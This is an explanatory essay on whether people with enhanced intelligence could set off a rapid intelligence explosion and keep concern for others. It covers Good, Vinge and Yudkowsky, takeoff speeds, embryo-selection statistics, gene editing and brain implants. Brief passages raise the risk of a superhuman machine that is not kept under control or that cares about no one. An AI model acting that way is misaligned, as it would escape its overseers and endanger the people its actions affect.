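# Whether people with enhanced intelligence could set off a rapid intelligence explosion, and whether they would still care about others

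## The two questions and where they came from

Human intelligence amplification is any method that makes a living or future person more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. Preventing lead poisoning in children is a weak form of it. The stronger proposals are to select embryos by their genes, edit those genes, put implants in the brain, or build a brain emulation. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular scanned brain, detailed enough to think as that brain would. Advocates of these stronger proposals hope for people more capable than anyone now alive.

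The prospect of people with enhanced intelligence raises two questions. The first is whether they could improve themselves, create still smarter people or build intelligent machines fast enough to produce a sudden jump far beyond present human ability. The second is whether they would keep ordinary human concern for other people.

Answering one question doesn't settle the other. If enhancement took two centuries, a generation at a time, the people at the end of it might still not care what happens to those who stayed as they were. If it took a year and the enhanced people were as kind as anyone alive today, everyone else would still have had no time to object, and kind people make mistakes. The evidence also differs, since speed depends on biology and how research works, while motive is a matter for psychology, genetics and some philosophy. The questions are connected in one way, because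 a slow change gives people more time to notice if something has gone wrong with their successors' motives.

"Concern for others" here means valuing other people's welfare for its own sake. People also often treat others well because they benefit from cooperating. Which motive they have seldom matters in ordinary life, but it would matter a great deal in someone so capable that they no longer needed anyone's cooperation. A related worry is value drift, a change in what a person or population fundamentally cares about that they would not have endorsed beforehand.

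### Intelligence, IQ and rarity

In this debate "intelligence" usually means the ability to solve problems where thinking is the bottleneck, such as proving a theorem. Thinking is mostly not the bottleneck in finding out whether a drug prevents strokes in old people, because somebody has to run the trial and wait. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, lists philosophical problem-solving first among the qualities worth increasing. The list also includes creativity, taste, wisdom, judgement, memory and speed.

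IQ captures part of this. A typical test samples vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles and short-term memory. People who do well on one kind of task tend to do well on the rest, and the score summarises what the tasks have in common. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, at 15 points. IQ measures rank, so a score of 130 places someone above roughly 98 per cent of people their age, but does not mean they are 1.3 times as intelligent as the average person. The tests barely measure the judgement needed to choose a problem worth ten years' work, and they do not measure whether someone cares about others. Benson-Tilsen calls IQ a "very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for problem-solving ability. Whether it is sufficient is debatable, and how debatable depends on how far up the scale one wants to go.

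If IQ follows the normal curve all the way up, the rarities are these:

| SD above the mean | IQ | Rarity | Expected number among 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 1 in 44 | 190 million |
| 3 | 145 | 1 in 741 | 11 million |
| 5 | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,400 |
| 6 | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 7 | 205 | 1 in 780 billion | 0.01 |

A large university will have people at 3 SD among its staff and students. The people at 5 SD in the whole world would fill a concert hall. At 7 SD, the curve implies that it would take the population of more than ninety Earths to expect one such person, and the chance that even one has existed among the hundred-odd billion people who have ever lived is about one in seven.

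Amplification counts as strong when it adds about 30 IQ points (2 SD) or more. This gain is small compared with the bottom row of the table, but if a group's average rose by 2 SD and its spread stayed the same, one member in 741 would be 5 SD above today's mean, about 4,700 times the present rate. Benson-Tilsen wants many people to reach a much higher level, 7 SD, because the problems raised by advanced AI may be too hard for anyone now alive. Benson-Tilsen thinks going beyond 7 SD would add unnecessary risk.

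Nobody has measured the far end of this scale. A test maker would have to examine some forty million people to find a dozen at 5 SD against whom to calibrate a test. A score like "IQ 205" is therefore an extrapolation. It describes where someone would stand if the causes of higher scores kept adding up beyond the range in which anyone has observed them. The normal curve cannot show whether the ability to solve hard problems would rise as fast as the score.

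### Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky

The idea of runaway growth in intelligence began with machines. The British statistician I. J. Good set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Decades later, the philosopher David Chalmers examined the argument at length in *The Singularity*, which describes each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn. The term now covers any process in which smarter minds make still smarter minds.

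The first inference is sound almost by definition, because a machine that beats people at everything intellectual also beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't guarantee that the improvements will continue, or that each will be no harder than the last. Each improvement might take more effort than the previous one freed up, in which case the process would slow down and stop. Most later disagreement about speed is about whether this would happen. Good did not dwell on theKquestion. He thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive within the twentieth century.

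Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The question of motive was therefore there from the start.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, extended the argument to include people. In a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. The paper describes four ways it could arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might, together with their users. Links between people and computers might grow so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists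 might improve the human brain.

Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification for the routes that run through people and their tools, and judged them very likely easier than pure AI because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". It is simpler to build on a working mind than to find out what a mind is and then construct one. Most of the projects Vinge suggested involve computers, such as chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and programs, better software for group work, the internet as a joint human and machine tool, and electrodes in nerves. The suggestions do not include the genetic methods at the centre of today's discussion.

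Vinge also distinguished weakly from strongly superhuman minds, which matters for any claim about how far amplification could go. A weakly superhuman mind would be like ours but run much faster. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, and speed alone might never produce one. Vinge suggested that a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's experience, might never arrive at one human insight. A person at 7 SD would have an unusually well-built human brain running at human speed, so they would fit neither category.

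Vinge had hoped that starting from people would be clearly safer than starting from machines, but ended up unconvinced. One of the paper's informal readers had remarked that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge reasoned that people carry millions of years of evolved rivalry, so a creature built from nothing might be kinder than "one with a kernel based on fang and talon". Vinge also saw a problem for a person who started out well. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and when it looks back, Vinge asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Vinge offered no evidence for these conjectures, but they are early statements of two worries that still divide people: that human nature is a poor starting point, and that even someone who starts out good may not stay that way.

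Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that superhuman AI would by default kill everyone, came to nearly the opposite view of human nature from Vinge's. He and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they describe people as coming "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. Alignment is the problem of making a powerful mind want what is good for the people its actions affect. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore see the human nature that Vinge considered baggage as the main advantage of enhancing people. They propose halting the race to build superhuman AI, enhancing some people, and giving them years or decades to solve alignment before anyone builds such a machine.

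### Hard and soft takeoff

People in this field call a rise in intelligence from about human level to far beyond it a takeoff, and they classify takeoffs by duration. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used three categories. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely for machines. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on speed, sets out these categories but finds the argument for his prediction weak.

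Hard and soft takeoff are older, looser terms. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion that goes from about human level to far beyond it in days to months, too fast for society to respond. A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades. Hard takeoff therefore covers all of Bostrom's fast band and the quicker part of his moderate one. Some writers are stricter. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique of Yudkowsky's forecasts, reserves the term for a rise within days or hours. It makes sense to draw the line somewhere near months because legislatures, courts and treaty negotiations take years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written about AI, warns that the world would have to settle its hardest questions far faster than human institutions are designed to, with little room for trial and error.

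Bostrom measures the takeoff from the point when a machine reaches human level. That starting point does not work for enhanced people, since people have always been at human level. The natural starting point for them is the day the first strongly enhanced people begin their own research. The laboratory work on enhancement and the childhoods of this first group then come before the takeoff. If the method works only on embryos, the childhood of every later generation falls within the takeoff.

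Feedback alone does not cause an explosion, either. The reading-group guide illustrates this with Google. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its own staff spend half a per cent of their working hours searching. They save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Each improvement speeds up the next, but by too little for anyone to notice. The process becomes explosive only near what Bostrom calls crossover, the point beyond which a system's own actions drive most of its further improvement. Enhanced people would reach crossover when they, rather than unenhanced scientists, contribute most of the progress in enhancement. A few dozen enhanced people in a field of many thousands might not reach that point, however brilliant they were.

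### A direct route and an indirect one

Enhanced people could set off a takeoff in two ways. The direct route is to make smarter people, who then make smarter people again. Its pace depends on cycle time, the time from one improvement in intelligence to the next improvement that it helps to produce. The indirect route is to build a machine that takes off. Enhancement may then need to succeed only once, because everything after the machine is finished happens at the machine's pace, regardless of how long a child takes to grow up.

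A finding about one route does not carry over to the other. For example, proof that human generations are too slow for a hard takeoff would not make the indirect route any less likely. Benson-Tilsen takes up the indirect route in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification and X-risk for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Several people had asked whether amplification would simply increase the number of clever people working on dangerous AI. Benson-Tilsen expects amplification to reduce the danger on balance, but in January 2026 published *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects the reasons to think it might increase the danger.

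The question of motive also differs between the two routes. The direct route involves only people's motives, while the indirect route adds the machine's, which may not resemble its builders'. Enhanced people who cared deeply about everyone could still build a machine that cared about no one if they overrated their understanding of it.

Brain emulation has features of both routes. An emulation begins as a particular person, so making one is a form of human amplification. Once it runs, it is software, and its owner can copy it, speed it up or give it more hardware. Benson-Tilsen's overview singles it out because, unlike the other methods, it isn't limited by the size of the skull, and because even a partial success might give AI developers a major and dangerous advance.

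For most of the time since 1993, this was a side topic in arguments about AI. It has lately drawn more attention and some money. In April 2026 Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, published *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, which called for scientists whose relevant projects needed funding. The exchange that revived the two questions in their present form began in November 2025, when the AI researcher Beren Millidge published an essay arguing that a "biosingularity", a takeoff through enhanced humans, would arrive decades later than one through AI and would pose a worse alignment problem. A LessWrong writer called kh answered in 2026 with *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. Both expect the human path to start later. Millidge conceded that the extra time to prepare was the human path's one possible advantage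 for alignment. kh replied with a long list of others, including that the takeoff itself would be slower and that people somewhat like us would probably have values somewhat like ours.

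## How much smarter genetic selection and editing could make people

Benson-Tilsen has more faith in giving a child a better genome from the start than in any other route to strong amplification. "This is the way that will work," Benson-Tilsen writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*. A weak version is already available to parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory. They can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted IQ, which adds a few points at best. The proposals for fifty points or more use the same statistics but extrapolate much further.

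### How a polygenic score works

Human genomes differ at millions of places, and the alternative forms found at each place are called variants. Geneticists measure a trait in hundreds of thousands of people, read their DNA, and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the trait on average. The effects are tiny. For example, one copy of a typical height variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre (Porneso 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). To predict the trait from a new genome, a computer counts the copies of each variant (none, one or two), multiplies each count by the variant's estimated effect, and adds up the results. The total is called a polygenic score.

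The usual measure of a score's quality is *r*, its correlation with the trait. The square of *r* is the share of the variance that the score explains. Benson-Tilsen cites a public score for IQ that explains just over 12 per cent, so *r* is about 0.35. This correlation is weak enough that IQ among people with the same score would still have an SD of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the general population.

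Scoring an embryo works the same way. An embryologist removes a few cells, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose which embryo to implant. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen like this in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to the phrase "genetic optimization" because nobody changes any DNA and parents can only pick from the embryos they already have.

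### Choosing the best of several embryos

If a couple has *n* embryos and implants the one with the highest score, the formula for the average gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

expected gain in IQ points = E(*n*) × *r* × 15/√2

E(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 0.56 for two draws and 1.54 for ten. Multiplying by *r* and by 15 converts an advantage in the score into IQ points. The formula divides by √2 because the embryos are siblings. The score varies half as much among siblings as in the population, measured by variance, so its standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √2.

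With ten embryos and a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance, the gain is 1.54 × 0.346 × 10.6, or about 5.7 points. If the score explained 33 per cent, the gain would be about 9.4 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long cost-benefit analysis by the independent researcher Gwern Branwen, reports that common variants could explain roughly 33 per cent of the variance in the IQ tests then in use, which made that the ceiling for scores built from those variants and tests.

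The first published estimates were higher. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed a spread among embryos that corresponds to a score explaining half the variance. The last column of the table gives their figures, and the other two apply the formula to weaker scores.

| Selection | Score explains 12% | Score explains 33% | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
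| Best of 2 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 9.2 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 11.9 | 19.8 | 24.3 |
| 5 generations of best of 10 | | | under 65 |
| 10 generations of best of 10 | | | under 130 |

Going from ten embryos to a thousand only doubles the gain, because each further step into the tail of a normal curve takes many more embryos than the last. Branwen puts the median for real couples at around five embryos, and some of those are lost to freezing, failed implantation or miscarriage. With the best score available in 2016, selecting from ten embryos was expected to add about 3 points. When Branwen modelled the embryo losses using data from two groups of IVF patients, the gain fell to 0.4 points in one and 0.7 in the other.

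### Why scores predict less well within families

The formula also overstates how useful the score is if *r* comes from a study of unrelated people. A mother whose variants favour learning may fill the house with books, so her children benefit even from variants she did not pass on to them. People of different ancestry may differ in both their DNA and their schooling for unrelated reasons. People also tend to marry others like themselves, so variants that have no biological connection end up in the same families. These effects raise the correlation between score and IQ among unrelated people, but the added correlation doesn't help in choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same house.

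Comparing siblings removes most of the problem. Researchers at Herasight, an American embryo-screening company, tested their score on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank, a large research database of British volunteers. The score's correlation with a reasoning test was 0.41 across the population, and the equivalent figure between siblings was 0.36, about an eighth lower. The drop was smaller among 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine and ten. Herasight keeps its method secret, so outsiders cannot rebuild the score. However, its researchers found a similar pattern with a score made from public data.

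*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a geneticist's critique, draws on a large sibling study in which genetic differences within families accounted for 14 per cent of the variance in IQ and 4 per cent of the variance in educational attainment. Even if a genetic score captured those IQ differences perfectly, using it to select from ten embryos would gain only about 6 IQ points.

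Much of the gap between the critic's estimates and the companies' exists because the companies correct for unreliable tests. The reasoning test in UK Biobank has thirteen questions and lasts a few minutes, and people who take it twice often get different results. This noise hides part of the relationship between genes and ability. Herasight's researchers correct for it, which raises the sibling figure from 0.36 to 0.46 and the gain from ten embryos from 5.8 points to 7.4. A similar correction would raise the critic's ceiling to nearly 8. The correction is reasonable because parents care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short quiz, but it assumes that the quiz measures only general ability and random noise.

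### What companies offer in late 2026

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York startup, published a technical document projecting a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that this is the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos. The projected advantage over an average embryo is about 7.2 points. The smaller number is the relevant one for parents, because without the test they would get an embryo chosen more or less at random.

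The projection is consistent with the standard formula. Nucleus reports that its model explains about 19 per cent of the variation, in a test on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry. With that figure, the formula predicts that the best of ten embryos would score 7.1 points above average and 14.2 above the worst. But the company has no measurements of children whose parents used the service.

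*Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) reports that a scientist at Herasight claimed gains of up to 9 points. Based on Herasight's corrected sibling figure, a couple would need about twenty viable embryos to expect a gain that large. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry is not European. In an American sample, it kept 66 per cent of its effect among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small.

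Advertising claims have gone beyond what these numbers support. Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with slogans such as "Have a smarter baby". In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulator, recommended that the company change or drop several claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the regulator found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy on subjects including IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk. Nucleus said it would appeal. It still sells the service, which screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and for traits including intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026).

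One of the regulator's objections was that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Selection can produce an average gain of 7 points and still often be wrong about individual embryos. If a score explains 19 per cent of the differences between siblings, the higher-scoring of two embryos will be the more intelligent about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), from the laboratory of the geneticist Shai Carmi, showed the same problem with height, which is easier to predict. The researchers looked at 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven of them, as Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reported, and in five families that child was shorter than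 the family average.

Professional bodies advise doctors against selecting embryos by polygenic score for now. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that the evidence does not support the practice's accuracy, safety or clinical value. The International Society of Psychiatric Genetics regards polygenic scores as research tools and does not recommend them for clinical use. Geneticists are divided. Porneso, who works in the field, recalls that many academics dismissed embryo selection as science fiction until they learned that some of their colleagues were behind the companies offering it.

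### Choosing chromosomes

These gains are all less than half an SD, far below the 2 SD that count as strong amplification. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. Larger gains require using more of the genetic variation that parents carry.

Embryo selection wastes most of it because it can only choose among whole embryos. An embryo with an excellent copy of chromosome 1 may have a poor copy of chromosome 7, and across the whole genome the better and worse copies mostly cancel out. Choosing each chromosome separately would avoid this. Each parent has two copies of each of 23 chromosomes and passes on one, so a child's genome involves 46 such choices. If every chromosome contributed equally to the polygenic score, taking the better copy each time would put the child about 3.8 SD above the couple's average, whereas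 the best of ten embryos is only 1.1 SD above it. The IQ gain would be about 20 points with a score that explains 12 per cent of the variance and 33 points with one that explains 33 per cent, which agrees with Branwen's estimate of roughly 2 SD.

No clinic can do this. Doing it would require either a way to read the DNA of a sperm or egg without destroying it, or a way to move chosen chromosomes between cells and still get a healthy embryo.

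### Iterated embryo selection

Iterated embryo selection repeats the choice over several generations in the laboratory before any child is born. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, first described it in 2009, according to MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced Shulman and Bostrom's article. It would go like this:

1. Technicians take skin or blood cells from a set of donors and turn them into stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell.
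2. They turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm. This is in-vitro gametogenesis.
3. They fertilise the eggs, read each embryo's DNA and keep the embryos with the highest scores.
4. They derive new stem cells from those embryos and return to the second step.
5. After enough rounds, a doctor implants one of the final embryos.

Biologists can already turn adult human cells into stem cells, read an embryo's DNA and derive stem cells from human embryos. They have bred mice from laboratory-made eggs, but nobody has turned a human stem cell into an egg or sperm fit to make a child. If this became possible, even one round of embryo selection would raise intelligence more than selection does today, because a skin sample could yield hundreds of eggs. Branwen thinks a gain of 1 to 2 standard deviations would then be realistic.

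Benson-Tilsen calls producing a cell with the right epigenome the main bottleneck. The epigenome is the set of chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. Eggs and sperm carry particular patterns of these marks, and an embryo with the wrong pattern may die or develop badly. Benson-Tilsen adds that biologists do not fully know what the right pattern is. One possible solution is to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised eggs, which already have the correct marks.

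Branwen imagines about a dozen rounds of selection, perhaps within a year once the method worked, at a cost of somewhere between $1 million and $100 million. The gains would shrink over successive rounds, because once every embryo carries the better variant at some place in the genome, there is nothing left to select there. A programme that keeps only a few embryos each time may also lose useful variants by accident. After so much mixing, the final embryos would hardly resemble any donor. Parents who wanted a child of their own could cross the result with their own cells, but they would lose most of the gains.

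Benson-Tilsen prefers a shortcut called iterated meiotic selection. Meiosis is the cell division that shuffles a person's chromosomes and halves their number. If biologists could trigger it in cells that keep growing in a dish, they could select among the resulting cells and recombine them without making an embryo each time. Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could give more than 10 SD of "raw selection" for very roughly $100,000 and a few months' work.

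Raw selection is measured on the polygenic score, and most of it does not translate into higher IQ. If a score explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, its correlation with IQ (*r*) is a little over a third. A genome 10 SD above average on that score should therefore produce a person about 3.3 SD above average in IQ, a gain of 50 points. If *r* is an eighth lower within families, as it was in Herasight's British sample, the gain is about 45 points.

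An average of 150 is far below 205, the level 7 SD above today's average that Benson-Tilsen wants for many people. But the children would still vary. If everything the score misses varied as much among them as it does now, about one in 26 would be above 175 and one in 22,000 above 205. The laboratory would need about 20 SD of raw selection to bring the average to 205 with the same score, or about 15 SD using Herasight's corrected figure. Improving the scores may therefore help as much as improving the cell biology.

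### Editing embryos

Editing changes variants directly, so it does not depend on how many embryos a couple has or which variants they carry, but a large gain would require many edits. Suppose 10,000 equally common variants with equal effects account for half the variance in IQ. Each favourable copy would then add about 0.15 points, so a gain of 50 points would take more than 300 successful edits in a single cell.

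In practice it would take many more edits, because a variant that predicts IQ may not affect it. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a score can work well using a marker that has no effect on IQ but is usually inherited with a variant that does. Choosing an embryo with the marker therefore usually selects the responsible variant too, whereas editing the marker alone does not change IQ. If only one edit in three hit a variant that affects IQ, the 300 edits would become about 1,000, each with some risk of damaging the cell.

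Clinical work is nowhere near that. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics, a New York company, is still trying to show that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Laboratories could in principle build the chosen genome from scratch instead of editing, but Branwen estimated that a complete synthetic human genome would cost around $1 billion and thought the method was probably decades away.

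### Editing the adult brain

All the methods described so far produce a baby, who needs years to grow up. Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait, and the adults could consent. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic estimate is that this could raise intelligence by at most 2 or 3 SD.

Editing could raise intelligence less in adults than in embryos because an adult brain has already been built. Some variants act before birth or in early childhood, through genes that later switch off. The periods when the brain easily learns certain things have passed, and any accumulated damage remains. An edit in a fertilised egg reaches every cell that descends from it, while an adult treatment has to reach billions of separate neurons and will miss many. These losses multiply, so if half of the relevant variants still mattered in adulthood and the edits reached half the cells, changes that would add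 50 points in an embryo might add about 12 in an adult.

Delivering editing tools to the brain is itself an unsolved problem, and the tools damage some of the DNA they touch. This damage is more serious in a patient's brain, which can't be replaced, than in an embryo, which can be discarded before implantation. Benson-Tilsen's range of 2 to 3 SD is a judgement about how these problems combine, not based on any experiment, and it seems generous.

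### Whether the gains would keep adding up

Every large figure above assumes that the effects of genetic variants add up, so that two variants that each add 0.15 points add 0.3 together. This must hold even for someone with thousands more favourable variants than anyone alive. The assumption works quite well within the ordinary range. Scores that simply sum the effects of variants predict differences between siblings, and Herasight's researchers found no sign that the effect of their score depended on family income, parental education or conflict at home.

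Outside that range it has to fail somewhere. In the example with 10,000 variants, an average person carries 10,000 unfavourable copies, and replacing them all would add 1,500 IQ points. That number is not credible, but it does show that a shortage of variants will not limit amplification. The limit will be the point at which the variants' effects stop adding up, and nobody knows where that is.

The factor of a third in Benson-Tilsen's calculation deals with only part of this problem. It allows for the score's errors but assumes they are the same kind at 10 SD as in the general population. A natural genome would score that high about once in 10²³ births, so no study has included one. Much smaller differences already make scores less accurate. They do worse in people of other ancestries, and Porneso points out that a score for educational achievement derived from sixteenth-century women would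 predict nothing today. Scores might also be less accurate for a genome assembled in a laboratory, because repeated shuffling or editing separates markers from the variants they stand for.

Chicken breeders have selected on many small genetic effects to produce birds that grow far faster than any in their original flocks, which is some evidence that a trait can change greatly before those effects stop adding up. Fast-growing chickens also suffer from weak legs and heart failure. Cloning an exceptional person would avoid the extrapolation, since the donor's genome has already produced one, but Branwen estimates that it could give a gain of at most 3 to 4 SD and thinks it is unlikely to be used.

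Evolution gives a more general reason for doubt. If greater intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children, and a simple genetic change could have provided it without drawbacks, natural selection should have spread that change long ago. Any change that could have evolved but didn't is therefore probably useless or harmful to reproduction. This argument is called Algernon's law, after the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose artificially raised intelligence does not last.

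The argument that evolution would already have made any easy improvement is strong against a single gene or drug that gives a large gain with no drawback, but much weaker against thousands of tiny gains. Suppose that one SD of IQ raised the number of surviving children by 1 per cent. A variant worth 0.15 IQ points would then raise it by 0.01 per cent. Chance overwhelms selection when an advantage is smaller than about one divided by twice the size of the breeding population. Geneticists often estimate that size at around 10,000 for early humans, which puts the threshold at 0.005 per cent. A variant so close to the threshold would spread very slowly, and new harmful mutations would keep appearing meanwhile. Evolution would therefore have left many small improvements unfinished, and selection in a laboratory can be far stronger than natural selection was.

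Benson-Tilsen gives other ways around the law. A brain that needs more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce, but the extra energy hardly matters now. People may also accept drawbacks that evolution selects against, such as having fewer children. Natural selection may even have worked against very high intelligence at some point, though if it did, it would be worth knowing why before anyone reversed the effect.

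Data from living people show little sign of a trade-off between intelligence and health. Among siblings, those with higher cognitive scores have a somewhat lower risk of high blood pressure, and the effects on most other common diseases are too small or uncertain to interpret. This is reassuring about a gain of 15 or even 30 IQ points, because millions of healthy people already have the IQ an average child would reach. It is much weaker evidence about a child with an IQ of 175, and there is nobody with an IQ of 205 to study. Developers could raise the target by a few points at a time and check each group for illness before going further, but they would have to wait for the children in each group to grow up.

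## Brain implants, added brain tissue and brain emulation

Besides gene editing, people have proposed making adults more intelligent by putting electrodes in the brain, adding tissue to it, or copying it into a computer. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods makes a person better at reasoning.

### What implants do now

A brain implant is a set of electrodes that a surgeon places in or on the brain. Some electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and others stimulate them. The best-known implant comes from Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. It has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot pushes into the cortex, the brain's outer layer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three users, all paralysed. They moved a computer cursor at up to 8 bits per second and recently averaged 6.5 hours of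 use a day. In one user, some threads slipped out of place after surgery, and engineers adjusted the software to compensate.

Neuralink has since moved on to speech. In September 2026 it released a video of a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, whose implant turns the words he thinks into sound. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) reports that he is the third participant in the company's speech trial. The implant helps him greatly, but it restores an ability that most people already have. *Not Prosthetics*, an essay on enhancement, argues that the market will keep companies on narrow targets like these, which need little bandwidth. Expanding someone's working memory would need far finer access to the brain.

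Other companies want to avoid surgery. In June 2026 Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presented a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the intact skull. More blood flows to neurons when they fire, so ultrasound can follow brain activity indirectly. Aleph hopes to record from a million separate points, each covering about 86,000 of the brain's 86 billion neurons on average. The method would record brain activity but not alter it. Constantin (2026), in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*, reports that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for a similar approach. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has joined Subsense as an adviser; the startup wants people to inhale nanoparticles instead of having an operation (Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). Neither Bridge Neurotech's funding nor Kurzweil's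 involvement is evidence that these methods work.

### Wiring the brain to itself

*Prosthetic connectivity* (2022) describes Benson-Tilsen's main idea for implants, which is to wire one part of the cortex to another without a computer. Electrodes in one part would record when neurons fire, and electrodes in the other would then make neurons fire there. Nobody would have to understand the signals, because the neurons would learn to use the new link as they learn to use natural ones.

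The argument that this would raise intelligence is based on anatomy. White matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about a tenth of a rodent's brain and half of a human's. It takes up space and uses energy, so humans would be unlikely to have evolved so much of it unless long-distance communication mattered. Wires are thinner and faster than nerve fibres, which might let engineers add connections that the skull would have no room for as nerve fibres.

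The obstacle is the number of connections. Present implants provide fewer than 10,000, and Benson-Tilsen thinks a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. Each connection needs an electrode at each end, so a million connections would take about 2,000 times as many electrodes as Neuralink's implant has. If engineers doubled the number of electrodes every two years, reaching that total would take 22 years. In *SFF's HSEE grant round*, Benson-Tilsen wrote that Neuralink seemed to be doing well commercially but that the technical path to many more connections was unclear.

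Even a million connections may be too few. The bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain contains over 200 million, so a million more would add only about half a per cent. Benson-Tilsen replies that new connections could matter more between areas that have almost none now. For example, a few tens of thousands of wires from the areas used in abstract thought to the visual cortex might let someone "see" patterns in their own thinking. The idea is attractive, but no experiment supports it, and the brain may already have every kind of connection it can use.

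Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. If two million electrodes each killed eight neurons, they would destroy 16 million, or 0.1 per cent of the cortex, which Benson-Tilsen suggests may already be too much. A wire also wouldn't carry the chemical signals that cross a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, or the feedback that the sending neuron often receives. Learning may depend on both.

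Living neurons might solve part of this problem. On 17 November 2026 Neuralink received an American patent on an interface made from lab-grown neurons. A surgeon would lay the neurons on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain and form connections. A device above them would read them with a camera or electrodes and stimulate them with light. This could avoid pushing a thread through tissue for every few connections. But a patent does not show that an invention works, and this invention isn't new. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) reports that two of the twelve inventors founded another company in 2021.

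### Why a link to a computer may not help

A brain implant that fed text into the brain or read commands from it would not speed up the step between reading a problem and having an idea about it. People already get most of what a computer can offer through their eyes. Receiving text through an implant would be much like listening to an audiobook, and sending commands through one would save the user some typing.

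To improve that step, a program would have to take in neural signals and return something more useful to the neurons than what they already had. Benson-Tilsen objects that nobody knows how to write such a program. A mathematician might still be able to explore a calculation by adjusting dozens of settings at once, faster than they could by hand. Or the brain might learn to use kinds of data that make no sense as a picture, such as the internal activity of a large AI model.

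*BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, takes the opposite view, arguing that brains and artificial neural networks represent the world so similarly that a fairly simple, mostly linear formula could translate between them. The only fundamental bottleneck would then be how fast a device could read from and write to the brain. If it were fast enough, people could download skills.

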